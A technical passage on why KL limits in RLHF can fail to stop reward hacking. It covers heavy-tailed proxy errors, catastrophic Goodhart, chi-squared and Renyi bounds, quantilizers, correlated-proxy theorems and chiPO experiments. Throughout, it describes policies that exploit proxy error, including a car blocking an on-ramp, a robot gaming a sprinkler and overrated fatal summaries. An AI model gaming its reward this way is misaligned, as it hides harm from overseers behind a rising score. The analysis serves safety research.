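Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at each step, which keeps training stable, while the policy still moves far over many steps. For exact steps, Huang and colleagues prove that the gap to the highest possible reward after t steps is at most (log C)/(ηt), where C is the original model's coverage number. Halving η and doubling the number of steps gives the same guarantee. The strength of the penalty at each step is therefore a poor guide to how far the final policy is from the original.

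Coverage does limit that distance. An exact tilt never has a KL above log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a top-scoring response, and the average over prompts is at most log C. For the four summaries, C is 20, so the limit is 3.0 nats. The limit helps little here, because the top-scoring summary is D, the invented one. Huang and colleagues take the reward as given, so "optimal" in their theorems means optimal for whatever score the developer trains on. A method that preserves coverage of the responses the proxy scores highest reaches them faster, whether or not those scores are accurate.

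The resets are also easy to overlook because they can happen without an explicit KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show this for the training objective of the Kimi models, which fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one to the reward. To use the bound on such a model, a developer has to keep the original weights and measure K by comparing the final policy with them directly.

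## Heavy-tailed error: when a KL limit guarantees nothing

The change-of-measure bound is finite if E₀[exp(λe)] is finite for at least one λ above 0. If that average is infinite for every positive λ, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest excess error is infinite for every KL budget above zero. A budget of 0.001 nats then gives no more protection than a budget of 8 nats.

Breuer and Csiszár prove the infinite case without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. Their proof truncates the errors and tilts what remains. A short version discards every reference response with an error above n, which uses almost no KL when n is large. The remaining errors are bounded, so their log-MGF ψₙ is finite, and the worst excess error within K nats is the minimum of (K + ψₙ(λ))/λ over λ > 0. If the minimizing λ shrinks toward 0 as n grows, the term K/λ grows without limit. If it stays above some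 δ > 0, then ψₙ(λ)/λ is at least ψₙ(δ)/δ, which also grows without limit because ψ(δ) is infinite.

*What's in a ball?* shows that if the reference distribution of the error is heavy-tailed, such as a lognormal, a power law or a distribution with a tail like exp(−√x), then every KL ball around it, however small, contains distributions whose mean is infinite. For example, suppose the reference density falls like exp(−√x) and an alternative falls like 1/x². The log-ratio of the two grows like √x, which has a finite average under the alternative, so the KL is finite, but the average of x is infinite. A policy that follows the alternative with probability 0.001 and the reference otherwise has at most a thousandth of that KL, and its average error is still infinite.

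### Raising the far tail to c/t

Kwa and colleagues construct the bad policies explicitly. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(λt) · P₀(e > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive λ. This definition is slightly narrower but still covers the usual examples. For a number c and a threshold t larger than c, they multiply the probability of every response with an error above t by one common factor, so that together these responses have probability c/t. They then scale down the probabilities of the other responses so that the total is still 1.

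Those responses have errors of at least t and now appear c/t of the time, so they add roughly c or more to the average error. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P₀(e > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P₀(e > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the product (c/t) log(1/P₀(e > t)) goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any size, the policy can have arbitrarily large excess error with arbitrarily small KL. The product tends to c with an exponential tail, P₀(e > t) = exp(−t), and grows with a Gaussian tail.

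Suppose P₀(e > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. This error has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and responses above t have an average error of 1.5t. Raising the part above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds 0.001 × 15,000, or about 15, to the average error. It costs

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.020 nats.

A Gaussian error of the same variance allows an excess of 0.17 at that KL. The same excess error of 15 gets cheaper as the threshold rises:

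| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | Tuned probability above t | KL for an excess error of 15 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0010 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00010 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000010 | 0.00029 |

For a centred exponential error of variance 1, no policy reaches a mean error of 15 with a KL divergence below 12.2 nats. Inspection would also do little to expose the policy in the third row, because a sample of 100 of its responses would have a 90 percent chance of containing only ordinary ones.

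*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives a version that needs only sampling. The policy draws n values, keeps the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise keeps one at random. The KL stays bounded as n grows, but if the tail falls like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, the average kept value grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

### Language models and the true reward

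Kwa and colleagues prove that a language model can carry out such a reweighting even though it chooses tokens one at a time. They multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The new policy picks each token with the probability that the reweighted distribution gives it after the tokens so far, which reproduces that distribution exactly. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the two policies equals the KL between their reward distributions.

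The theorem requires that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation fits, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. An agent in an unpredictable environment may not fit, because it cannot raise the odds of a lucky outcome its actions do not control.

Kwa and colleagues state these results for the proxy reward, and a corollary covers the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL goes to zero while their proxy reward goes to infinity. The change-of-measure inequality still applies to the true reward, and its upper bound on the true gain goes to zero, so in the limit the proxy gain is entirely error.

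The corollary on "catastrophic Goodhart" (after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) describes wasted optimization rather than a large loss of true reward. If the lower tail of the true reward r is Gaussian with variance 1, the policy that gains 15 units of error at a KL of 0.02 nats can lower the average of r by at most 0.2. Unlimited harm at small KL requires a heavy lower tail in r itself. The construction then applies to −r, and a policy almost identical to the reference can have an arbitrarily bad average true reward.

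Newer theory has not closed this gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds how far a learner falls short of the best KL-penalized policy when its reward model is wrong, but the guarantees assume light-tailed noise. The paper leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the policy that maximizes r̂ − β · KL reaches an arbitrarily high true reward as β goes to 0.

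The published proof does not establish this. It splits the tuned policy's responses at their median proxy reward and bounds the average true reward from below by half the lower group's average plus half the overall average. It then assumes the overall average is infinite in the limit, which is the claim to be proved. Independence also appears nowhere in the proof, and the theorem is false without it. The jointly Gaussian example with σ_r = 1, σ_e = 2 and correlation −0.75 has light tails and an unbounded true reward, but tuning lowers the average true reward by 1.41 at 8 nats.

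If r and e are independent under the reference, they stay independent under the tuned policy, because the optimal policy's weight on each response, exp(λr̂) with λ = 1/β, factorizes into exp(λr) · exp(λe). The distribution of r is then the reference distribution tilted by exp(λr) alone, as if the proxy had no error. As λ grows, this tilt moves nearly all probability toward the highest values of r, so if the true reward is unbounded, it rises without limit.

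The argument requires E₀[exp(λr̂)] to be finite for every λ, because λ goes to infinity as β goes to 0. This is a stronger condition than light tails. Let r be Gaussian with variance 1, and let e be an independent exponential error with mean 1. The exponential moment is then finite only for λ below 1, so no optimal policy exists once β falls to 1. For λ below 1, the true gain is λ and the average error is 1/(1 − λ), so the true gain never reaches 1, however large the KL budget. At 8 nats, the true gain is 0.91 and the excess error is 10.0. With Gaussian error of the same variance, both are 2.83.

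The outcome also depends on the error's tail when a developer keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if r and e are independent, the error is heavy-tailed, and the tail of r is sufficiently lighter, then the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential, the average true reward of the kept responses grows without limit.

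El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a bounded true reward with an independent power-law error. They find that selecting on the proxy can become counterproductive once the share kept falls to about √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is the top 14 percent, a KL divergence of about 2 nats. Lowering it to the top 1 percent, or 4.6 nats, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

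### Unbiased errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. A natural weaker one is that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero among responses with the same true reward. Kwa and colleagues show by example that this is not enough. Let the true reward r be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. When r lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise it is zero.

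Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy band, where the error's spread is twice that of r. Kwa and colleagues say the true reward of the highest-scoring responses tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1. Within the band, a response with a higher r needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so the highest-scoring responses concentrate at the band's top edge. Their conclusion still holds because the true reward stays bounded, whereas under independence it would grow without limit.

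Moving the noisy band to between −2 and −1 lowers the limit of the true reward to −1, below the reference average of 0. A policy tilted toward this proxy has the same limit. Tuning helps at first, raising the true reward by 0.75 at about 1 nat. The gain falls to 0.53 by 2.4 nats, and at 8 nats the true reward is 0.60 below where it started, with an excess error of 6.4. Every tail here is Gaussian or lighter, so the KL bound on the error holds throughout, but it does not prevent the loss of true reward.

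Equalizing the variance of the error does not help if its tails can still differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but with a slightly thicker power-law tail for worse outputs. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average true reward goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked only the error's mean and variance at each level of true reward would not detect the problem.

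*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two other cases. When r and e are jointly Gaussian and r has the larger variance, the true reward of the selected responses grows without limit, whatever the correlation. This agrees with the condition for tilting, which can lower the true reward only if e has a larger variance than r.

In their other case, the true reward is exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly where it is small. With suitable parameters, the error has exactly the t⁻³ tail from the worked example, and the average true reward of responses scoring above 100 is about one in a million, compared with 1 overall. The weight of the tail alone does not determine the loss in quality. In their formula, a lighter power-law tail makes the true reward vanish faster, because an error of a given size then occurs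 only at even lower true rewards.

### Finitely many outputs

A real model's errors are always bounded, so the theorems on heavy tails never strictly apply. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

If the errors are bounded, the worst-case excess error is finite, but it can still be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose the errors have the t⁻³ tail, but any error above a cap is set equal to the cap. A policy that uses 0.02 nats of KL divergence to make outputs at the cap more likely gets an excess error of about 0.3 if the cap is 100, about 10 if it is 10,000 and about 600 if it is a million. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the developer knows the size of the largest errors.

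A simple calculation shows which outputs matter. Take one output whose error is B above average and whose reference probability is s. A policy that writes it with probability q, and otherwise follows the reference, has an excess error of qB and a KL of at most q · log(1/s). Each nat therefore buys at least

B / log(1/s)

of excess error, for budgets up to log(1/s). The rarity of an output enters only through its logarithm, while its error enters in full.

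For the fatal summary with a true reward of −10,000 and a reference probability of one in a million, this comes to 10,002/13.8, or about 720 units of error per nat. Kwa and colleagues found far less error per nat when they searched for high-scoring token strings. Their best string scored 1.9 above the average response, and its log-probability under the reference model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. A string that rare would need an error of about 1,340 to yield even one unit per nat.

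An error is heavy-tailed if this exchange rate, applied to all outputs above a threshold together, has no upper limit. In a finite model the rate has a maximum, but no theorem guarantees that the maximum is small.

### Where heavy tails could come from

The reward model is the obvious place to look for the source of a heavy tail, but the scores of open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The true reward is harder to rule out, because if catastrophes that the proxy misses, like the lethal summary, give it a heavy tail, the error has that tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the same possibility but call it speculative, because their theorems assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and here it would not be. The change-of-measure argument does not need independence, so the point still holds for a KL limit.

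Feedback between a system and its users may also cause heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The test measure underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best measured score (61,099) has a true score of 986, while the best true score is 56,539. The errors in the simulation look heavy-tailed. The simulation is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is not compelling evidence about real systems.

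Some tasks have inherently heavy-tailed stakes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would only move the heavy tail into the error, and the reward would no longer penalize a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems show that bad policies exist within the KL budget, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find them. They describe these low-KL policies as one family of high-reward policies among others. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL will more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement.

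They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the proxy and how severely. When KL is fixed, raising the severity means lowering either the frequency or the quality, and they argue that lowering the quality gives a higher proxy score. They therefore think the true reward will probably end up near its starting level.

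The t⁻³ example points the same way as this argument but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Let r be Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of the error. With a KL limit of 8 nats, a policy can achieve nearly the full true gain of 4 and use the last 0.02 nats to gain 15 units of error. Moving one more nat from quality to exploitation loses only about 0.25 in true reward and gains more than 600 in error, even with the threshold kept at 10,000, so a perfect optimizer of the proxy would keep shifting nats to exploitation.

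Reinforcement learning has to sample the extreme outputs before it can raise their probability. Under the t⁻³ tail, the largest error in a billion reference samples is typically around 1,000, and errors above 10,000 would probably not appear. Training therefore cannot jump straight to the policies in the table. It can still approach them in steps if moderately overrated outputs lead toward more overrated ones, for instance when both use the same trick to different degrees. The KL budget and the tail of the errors don't determine whether such a path exists.

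## Chi-squared, Rényi and Hölder bounds for errors with only a few moments

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a rare output that the policy makes a billion times as likely adds only about 21 nats each time the policy writes it. This is why a KL limit fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Limits on the square of the ratio, or on its largest value, restrict such outputs much more. With these stricter limits, the developer needs only the variance or some other finite moment of the error instead of the whole curve ψ.

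### The variance bound

The likelihood ratio w averages 1 under the reference, so the excess error is a covariance:

excess error = E₀[(w − 1)(e − E₀e)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w under the reference is the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E₀[w²] − 1, and therefore

excess error ≤ √(Var₀(e) · χ²).

The chi-squared bound requires only that the error have finite variance. For the tuned policy over the four summaries, E₀[w²] is 1.753, so χ² is 0.753 and the bound is √(0.90 × 0.753) = 0.82. The actual excess error is 0.80, and the best KL bound is 0.84.

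The difference is much larger for the error with the t⁻³ tail, whose variance is 0.75. Any policy with a χ² of at most 1 has an excess error of at most 0.87. The policy that raised the error by 15 units with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² near a million.

The inequality becomes an equality when w rises in a straight line with the error:

w = 1 + c · (e − E₀e).

With c = 0.915, the formula gives the four summaries probabilities of 0.500, 0.026, 0.287 and 0.187. Their χ² is again 0.753, and the excess error is 0.82, exactly the bound. When χ² exceeds 0.90, the formula would give the terse summary B a negative probability, so no policy reaches the bound. A policy that always writes D has a χ² of 19, which gives a bound of 4.1, though no error exceeds 3.

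### Hölder's inequality

Hölder's inequality generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to other pairs of moments. Take p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

E_π|e − E₀e| = E₀[w · |e − E₀e|] ≤ (E₀|e − E₀e|^p)^(1/p) · (E₀[w^q])^(1/q).

The Rényi divergence of order q is D_q = log E₀[w^q]/(q − 1). Since (q − 1)/q equals 1/p, the last factor is exp(D_q/p), and

E_π|e − E₀e| ≤ (p-th moment)^(1/p) · exp(D_q/p).

The left side is an average absolute deviation, so it is at least as large as the excess error and does not shrink to zero when the two policies are identical. At p = q = 2 the bound is √(Var₀(e) · (1 + χ²)), slightly weaker than the covariance version.

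| Limit on the tuned policy | Needed about the error under π₀ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Range, b − a | (b − a) · TV |
| KL | ψ(λ) at some λ > 0 | (K + ψ(λ))/λ |
| D_q with q = 4/3 | Fourth moment, m₄ | m₄^(1/4) · exp(D_q/4) |
| χ², where D₂ = log(1 + χ²) | Variance | √(Var₀(e) · χ²) |
| D₃ | Moment of order 1.5, m | m^(2/3) · exp(2D₃/3) |
| Largest ratio, M = exp(D_∞) | Average absolute deviation | M · E₀\|e − E₀e\| |

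Suppose the error has a power-law tail, P₀(e > t) = t^(−a) with a above 1. Only moments below order a are finite, so Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound exactly when the order q of the divergence is above a/(a − 1). The order must be above 1.5 for the t⁻³ tail, and above 3 for a tail of t^(−1.5), which has infinite variance.

Lower orders fail. Raise the total probability of errors above t to c/t, as in the construction by Kwa and colleagues. These outputs then contribute

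(c/t)^q · t^(a(q−1)) = c^q · t^(aq − a − q)

to E₀[w^q]. If q is below a/(a − 1), the exponent of t is negative. The divergence then goes to zero as t rises, while the excess error stays at c or more.

PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with only a variance use the same step. There a predictor's error is its true loss minus its loss on N training examples. If a single loss has variance at most κ², the squared error averages at most κ²/N over random training sets. By Markov's inequality, its average under the prior is at most κ²/(Nδ) with probability 1 − δ. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives, for every learned distribution π at once,

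average gap between true and training loss ≤ κ · √((1 + χ²)/(Nδ)).

Using only the variance gives a looser bound, because it depends on 1/δ instead of the log(1/δ) that bounded losses allow. With 1,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a predictor fixed in advance, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.071 using only the variance and 0.039 using the log(1/δ) bound. At 99.9 percent confidence, the margins are 0.50 and 0.059.

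### Capped likelihood ratios and quantilizers

At p = 1, the far end of the family, the developer limits the largest likelihood ratio to M. The bound M · E₀|e − E₀e| can be halved when only the excess error matters, because deviations above and below the mean contribute equally to the average, but only those above it can increase the excess error. For the four summaries and a cap of M = 4, half the bound is 1.2, which equals the exact worst case, the average error over the worst quarter of reference responses.

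The policy with the most proxy reward under such a cap samples from the reference and keeps only the top share s by proxy score, with s = 1/M. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximize expected utility, such as an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

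For any nonnegative cost c, a quantilizer's average cost is E₀[w · c], which is at most 1/s times the reference's average cost because w is capped at 1/s. This bound applies even if we don't know which outputs are costly. The cap is necessary for the bound to hold for every such cost, because if some set of outputs became more than 1/s times as likely, a cost concentrated on that set would violate the bound.

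In the earlier example of the lethal summary E, with its true reward at −10,000, a quantilizer that samples from the top half by the repaired model's score almost always writes A and writes E twice in a million responses. Its true gain is 0.24, compared with −9.8 for the tuned policy that wrote E once in a thousand responses.

### The price of assuming less

Best-of-n shows what the weaker assumption costs, because its divergences have simple formulas. For n = 64 the KL is 3.17, as the formula for best-of-n gives. Mroueh derives limits for other divergences in the same way, and for chi-squared the limit is

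χ² ≤ (n − 1)²/(2n − 1),

with equality when no scores tie. At n = 64 this is 31.25.

| n | KL | χ² | Bound if sub-Gaussian (factor σ²) | Bound from variance σ² alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.13σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.92σ | 2.69σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.25 | 2.52σ | 5.59σ |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 | 3.02σ | 11.3σ |
| 8,100 | 8.00 | 4,049 | 4.00σ | 63.6σ |

For four samples, the variance bound is almost as tight as the sub-Gaussian bound, despite its weaker assumption. As n increases, the sub-Gaussian bound grows like √(2 log n) and the variance bound like √(n/2), so by n = 64 the variance bound is more than twice as large.

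The variance bound is tight for best-of-n sampling. It equals the limit that Hartley and David found in 1954 for the expected maximum of n independent draws with standard deviation σ, which is (n − 1)σ/√(2n − 1) above the mean. For each n, some distribution attains this limit. For n = 64, that distribution has a median 0.18σ below its mean and a maximum 11.3σ above it. If the proxy ranks responses by an error with this distribution, the excess error of best-of-64 equals the bound, 5.59σ. With Gaussian errors, it would be about 2.34σ.

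Using higher moments recovers much of the difference. If the fourth moment is 3σ⁴, as for a Gaussian, the Hölder bound with q = 4/3 gives 3.01σ for best-of-64. If the fourth moment is ten times larger, the bound is 5.35σ, still below the variance bound. A developer who trusts a rough estimate of the fourth moment can therefore drop the sub-Gaussian assumption and get a bound that is only modestly looser.

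### Small KL, large χ²

Rényi divergences never decrease as the order rises, so K ≤ log(1 + χ²), and a small χ² guarantees a small KL. For any policy at 8 nats of KL, χ² is at least e⁸ − 1, or about 2,980, and the variance bound is at least about 55σ.

Knowing K alone gives no upper bound on χ². If tuning raises an output's probability from s to v, it adds about v²/s to χ² but only about v · log(v/s) to the KL. When the tuned policy began writing the lethal summary once in a thousand responses, K rose by only 2 percent, while χ² rose from 0.52 to 1.52.

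With the lethal summary's true reward at −10,000, the variance of the repaired model's error is about 100, nearly all of it from that summary. The variance bound is then √(100 × 1.52) = 12.3, so the true gain is at least −12.1. The actual gain is −9.8, and the KL bound guaranteed only that it was at least −314. This comparison assumes that the developer knows the variance, but the estimate from a sample without the lethal summary would be 0.009.

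An ordinary KL-penalized optimum can have a very large χ². Tilting a Gaussian score to a KL of K nats gives χ² = e^(2K) − 1. At 8 nats this is about 8.9 million, compared with 4,049 for best-of-8,100 at the same KL. The variance bound for the tilted policy is then 2,981σ, although its error can be at most 4σ if the errors are Gaussian.

Rényi orders below 1 do not help with heavy tails, because they constrain the policy less than KL does. D_α is at most K when α is below 1, so every policy that satisfies a KL limit also satisfies the same limit on D_α. A limit on D_α can even allow outputs that the reference could never produce. A policy that writes such outputs 10 percent of the time and otherwise follows the reference has infinite KL, but its D_½ is 0.105.

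The lower ceiling that Mroueh derives for rewards that are also sub-Gaussian under the tuned policy uses these orders:

gain in any reward ≤ √(2 · ((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ₀²) · D_α/α), for 0 < α < 1.

Here σ₀² and σ_π² are the sub-Gaussian factors under the reference and the tuned policy, so the bound is vacuous when the error is heavy-tailed. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, D_α equals αK, and the bound is σ√(2K) at every order α. Mroueh also cites experiments in which constraints based on related divergences, with α between 0 and 1, produced smaller reward gains than a KL constraint.

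### Correlated proxies

The variance bound uses the error r̂ − r, so it requires the proxy and the true reward to be in the same units. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan remove that requirement in *Correlated Proxies* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

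The original reward model for the four summaries has a correlation of −0.57 with the true reward, so the loss from optimizing it does not count as reward hacking under the definition.

Their main theorem measures each gain in standard deviations under the reference:

true gain/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to r̂/σ_r̂ − ρ · r/σ_r, the residual from a linear regression of the normalized proxy on the true reward. This residual has variance 1 − ρ². Errors that only rescale the true reward don't contribute to it.

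For the repaired reward model, ρ is 0.995. The policy with probabilities 0.86, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 has a χ² of 0.519 and a true gain of 0.190. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.185, compared with 0.12 from the plain variance bound and 0.10 from the KL bound. Much of the repaired model's error comes from compressing the scale, which is not part of the error in the theorem.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain in standard deviations is at most √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times that maximum. Best-of-4 on a Gaussian proxy reaches 91 percent of the maximum, so a correlation ρ above 0.42 is enough. Best-of-64 reaches 42 percent and needs a correlation above 0.91. Best-of-8,100 reaches about 6 percent and needs one above 0.998.

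For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but no policy has a certified gain above zero. Optimizing the lower bound is still useful there because it never makes the true reward worse than the reference policy's.

For agents, the χ² in the theorem must compare occupancy measures, the distributions of the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes in them, with later steps discounted. Comparing the action probabilities in each situation separately is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state with a small probability at each step, and another policy doubles that probability. As the number of steps grows and the probability shrinks, the per-step divergence goes to zero, but the share of time spent in the bad state still rises by about a third. The paper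 proves that, for a very broad class of divergences, no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a reference policy and a flawed proxy:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward penalizes commute time. Unrestricted optimization makes a self-driving car stop on the on-ramp, so that the highway stays fast while everyone behind it waits.
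- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin and the proxy stresses its price over the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.
- In the language-model test, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one plays the true reward.

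The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with different random seeds. Each regularized column uses the best penalty strength, and the occupancy columns use the better of two ways to measure occupancy.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
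| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered more than choosing between χ² and KL. Penalizing actions brought almost no improvement over the reference policy. KL did better than χ² in the pandemic simulator.

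For the language model, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27, compared with 0.07 for χ²). The stronger evidence for χ² is its reliability. When GPT-4o mini compared outputs with the reference model's, the five χ² runs won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12 and 54 percent, because one of them hacked the proxy. The χ² penalty also beat the reference at five of the nine strengths tested, spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at two neighboring strengths. A wider range of working strengths matters because a developer without the true reward cannot pick the best strength afterwards.

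These experiments do not certify anything in the theorem's sense. The "true" reward for the language model is itself a learned model, which the researchers found could be hacked with enough optimization. In the other environments, they had to estimate the occupancy ratios with a classifier, and they discarded the highest and lowest 1 percent of terms when averaging them into χ². If a policy exploited an extreme output once in a thousand steps, this trimming would remove its largest ratios from the estimate.

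### χ² in preference training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a χ² penalty to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method for training on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log w as the reward of a response and fits it to the comparisons. The paper's variant, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, which amounts to penalizing χ² and KL together.

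The χ² term reduces how much the optimal policy can raise the probability of a single response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal likelihood ratio can be as large as exp(R/β) under KL alone, but is at most about 1 + R/β with the χ² term. At R/β = 10, these bounds are roughly 22,000 and 11.

One example from Huang and colleagues has four possible responses and N comparisons. One response is safe, with half the reference probability and a true reward of 1/2. Two others each have probability 1/(2N), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth has reward 0. With substantial probability neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may favor the wrong one. If it does, then with N = 1,000 and β = 0.032 the DPO policy produces the worthless rare response more than 99.9 percent of the time, whereas the χPO policy produces it 0.8 percent of the time and the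 safe one nearly always. A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here, but the paper also gives a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β.

Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, and with high probability, the true reward of the trained policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √((1 + χ²(π*)) · log(|Π|/δ)/N),

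where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ the chance of failure and V a limit on the differences between the rewards that the candidates imply. The divergence in the formula belongs to π*, not to the trained policy. Comparing with the reference itself sets χ² to zero, so the trained policy is never much worse than where it started. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst divergence among all the candidates.

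The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. A reward model's error under another policy is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its error on the reference's responses, and the penalty cancels that growth. However, the result requires the candidates to include the ideal regularized policy, and the best β depends on unknown quantities. The factor e^(2R), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, is already about 3,000 at R = 4.

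They tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the results against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The large differences come from settings where DPO barely restrains the policy. χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same β restrains the policy more, and χPO's policies ended up much closer to the reference in KL. With each method at its best setting, the two differ by 0.7 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. The results therefore support χPO as the safer choice when nobody can tune β well, but not as a way to reach higher quality.

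### The reference must already be capable

A useful skill that the reference almost never shows looks the same to these divergences as a rare disaster. Suppose tuning raises a model's success rate on a task from p to one half. The least divergence this requires is:

| Success rate of the reference | KL | χ² | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.3σ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 24 | 4.9σ |
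| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 249 | 15.8σ |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 250,000 | 500σ |

The KL divergence needed to learn a rare skill grows with the logarithm of the skill's rarity, while the χ² divergence grows linearly with it. A χ² limit strict enough to give a useful guarantee would rule out learning the skills in the last two rows.

For a pass-or-fail checker, this translates into a simple condition. If the checker gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of the reference's responses, the error's variance is at most ε. When tuning raises the pass rate from a small p to one half with the least possible χ², the certified true gain is about

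½ · (1 − √(ε/p)).

This is positive only if the checker errs less often than the reference succeeds. A checker that errs once in a thousand tries can certify progress on a task that the reference solves once in a hundred tries, but not on one it solves once in ten thousand. Without a condition like this, every pass the model learned to produce could be a checker error.

Long responses make the problem worse. For independent tokens, 1 + χ² multiplies from token to token, while KL adds. Over 1,000 tokens, a slight change of style with a χ² of 0.01 per token gives a KL of about 5 nats but a χ² of about 21,000. The variance bound would then be 145σ, even though the change may be harmless. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes the related argument that methods that constrain token probabilities suppress reward hacking but restrict the policy so much that performance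 suffers.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a corollary that if the reference policy's true reward is within δ of the best possible, the tuned policy's true reward is within δ minus its certified gain. The method therefore gives a strong guarantee of quality only when the reference policy is already good.

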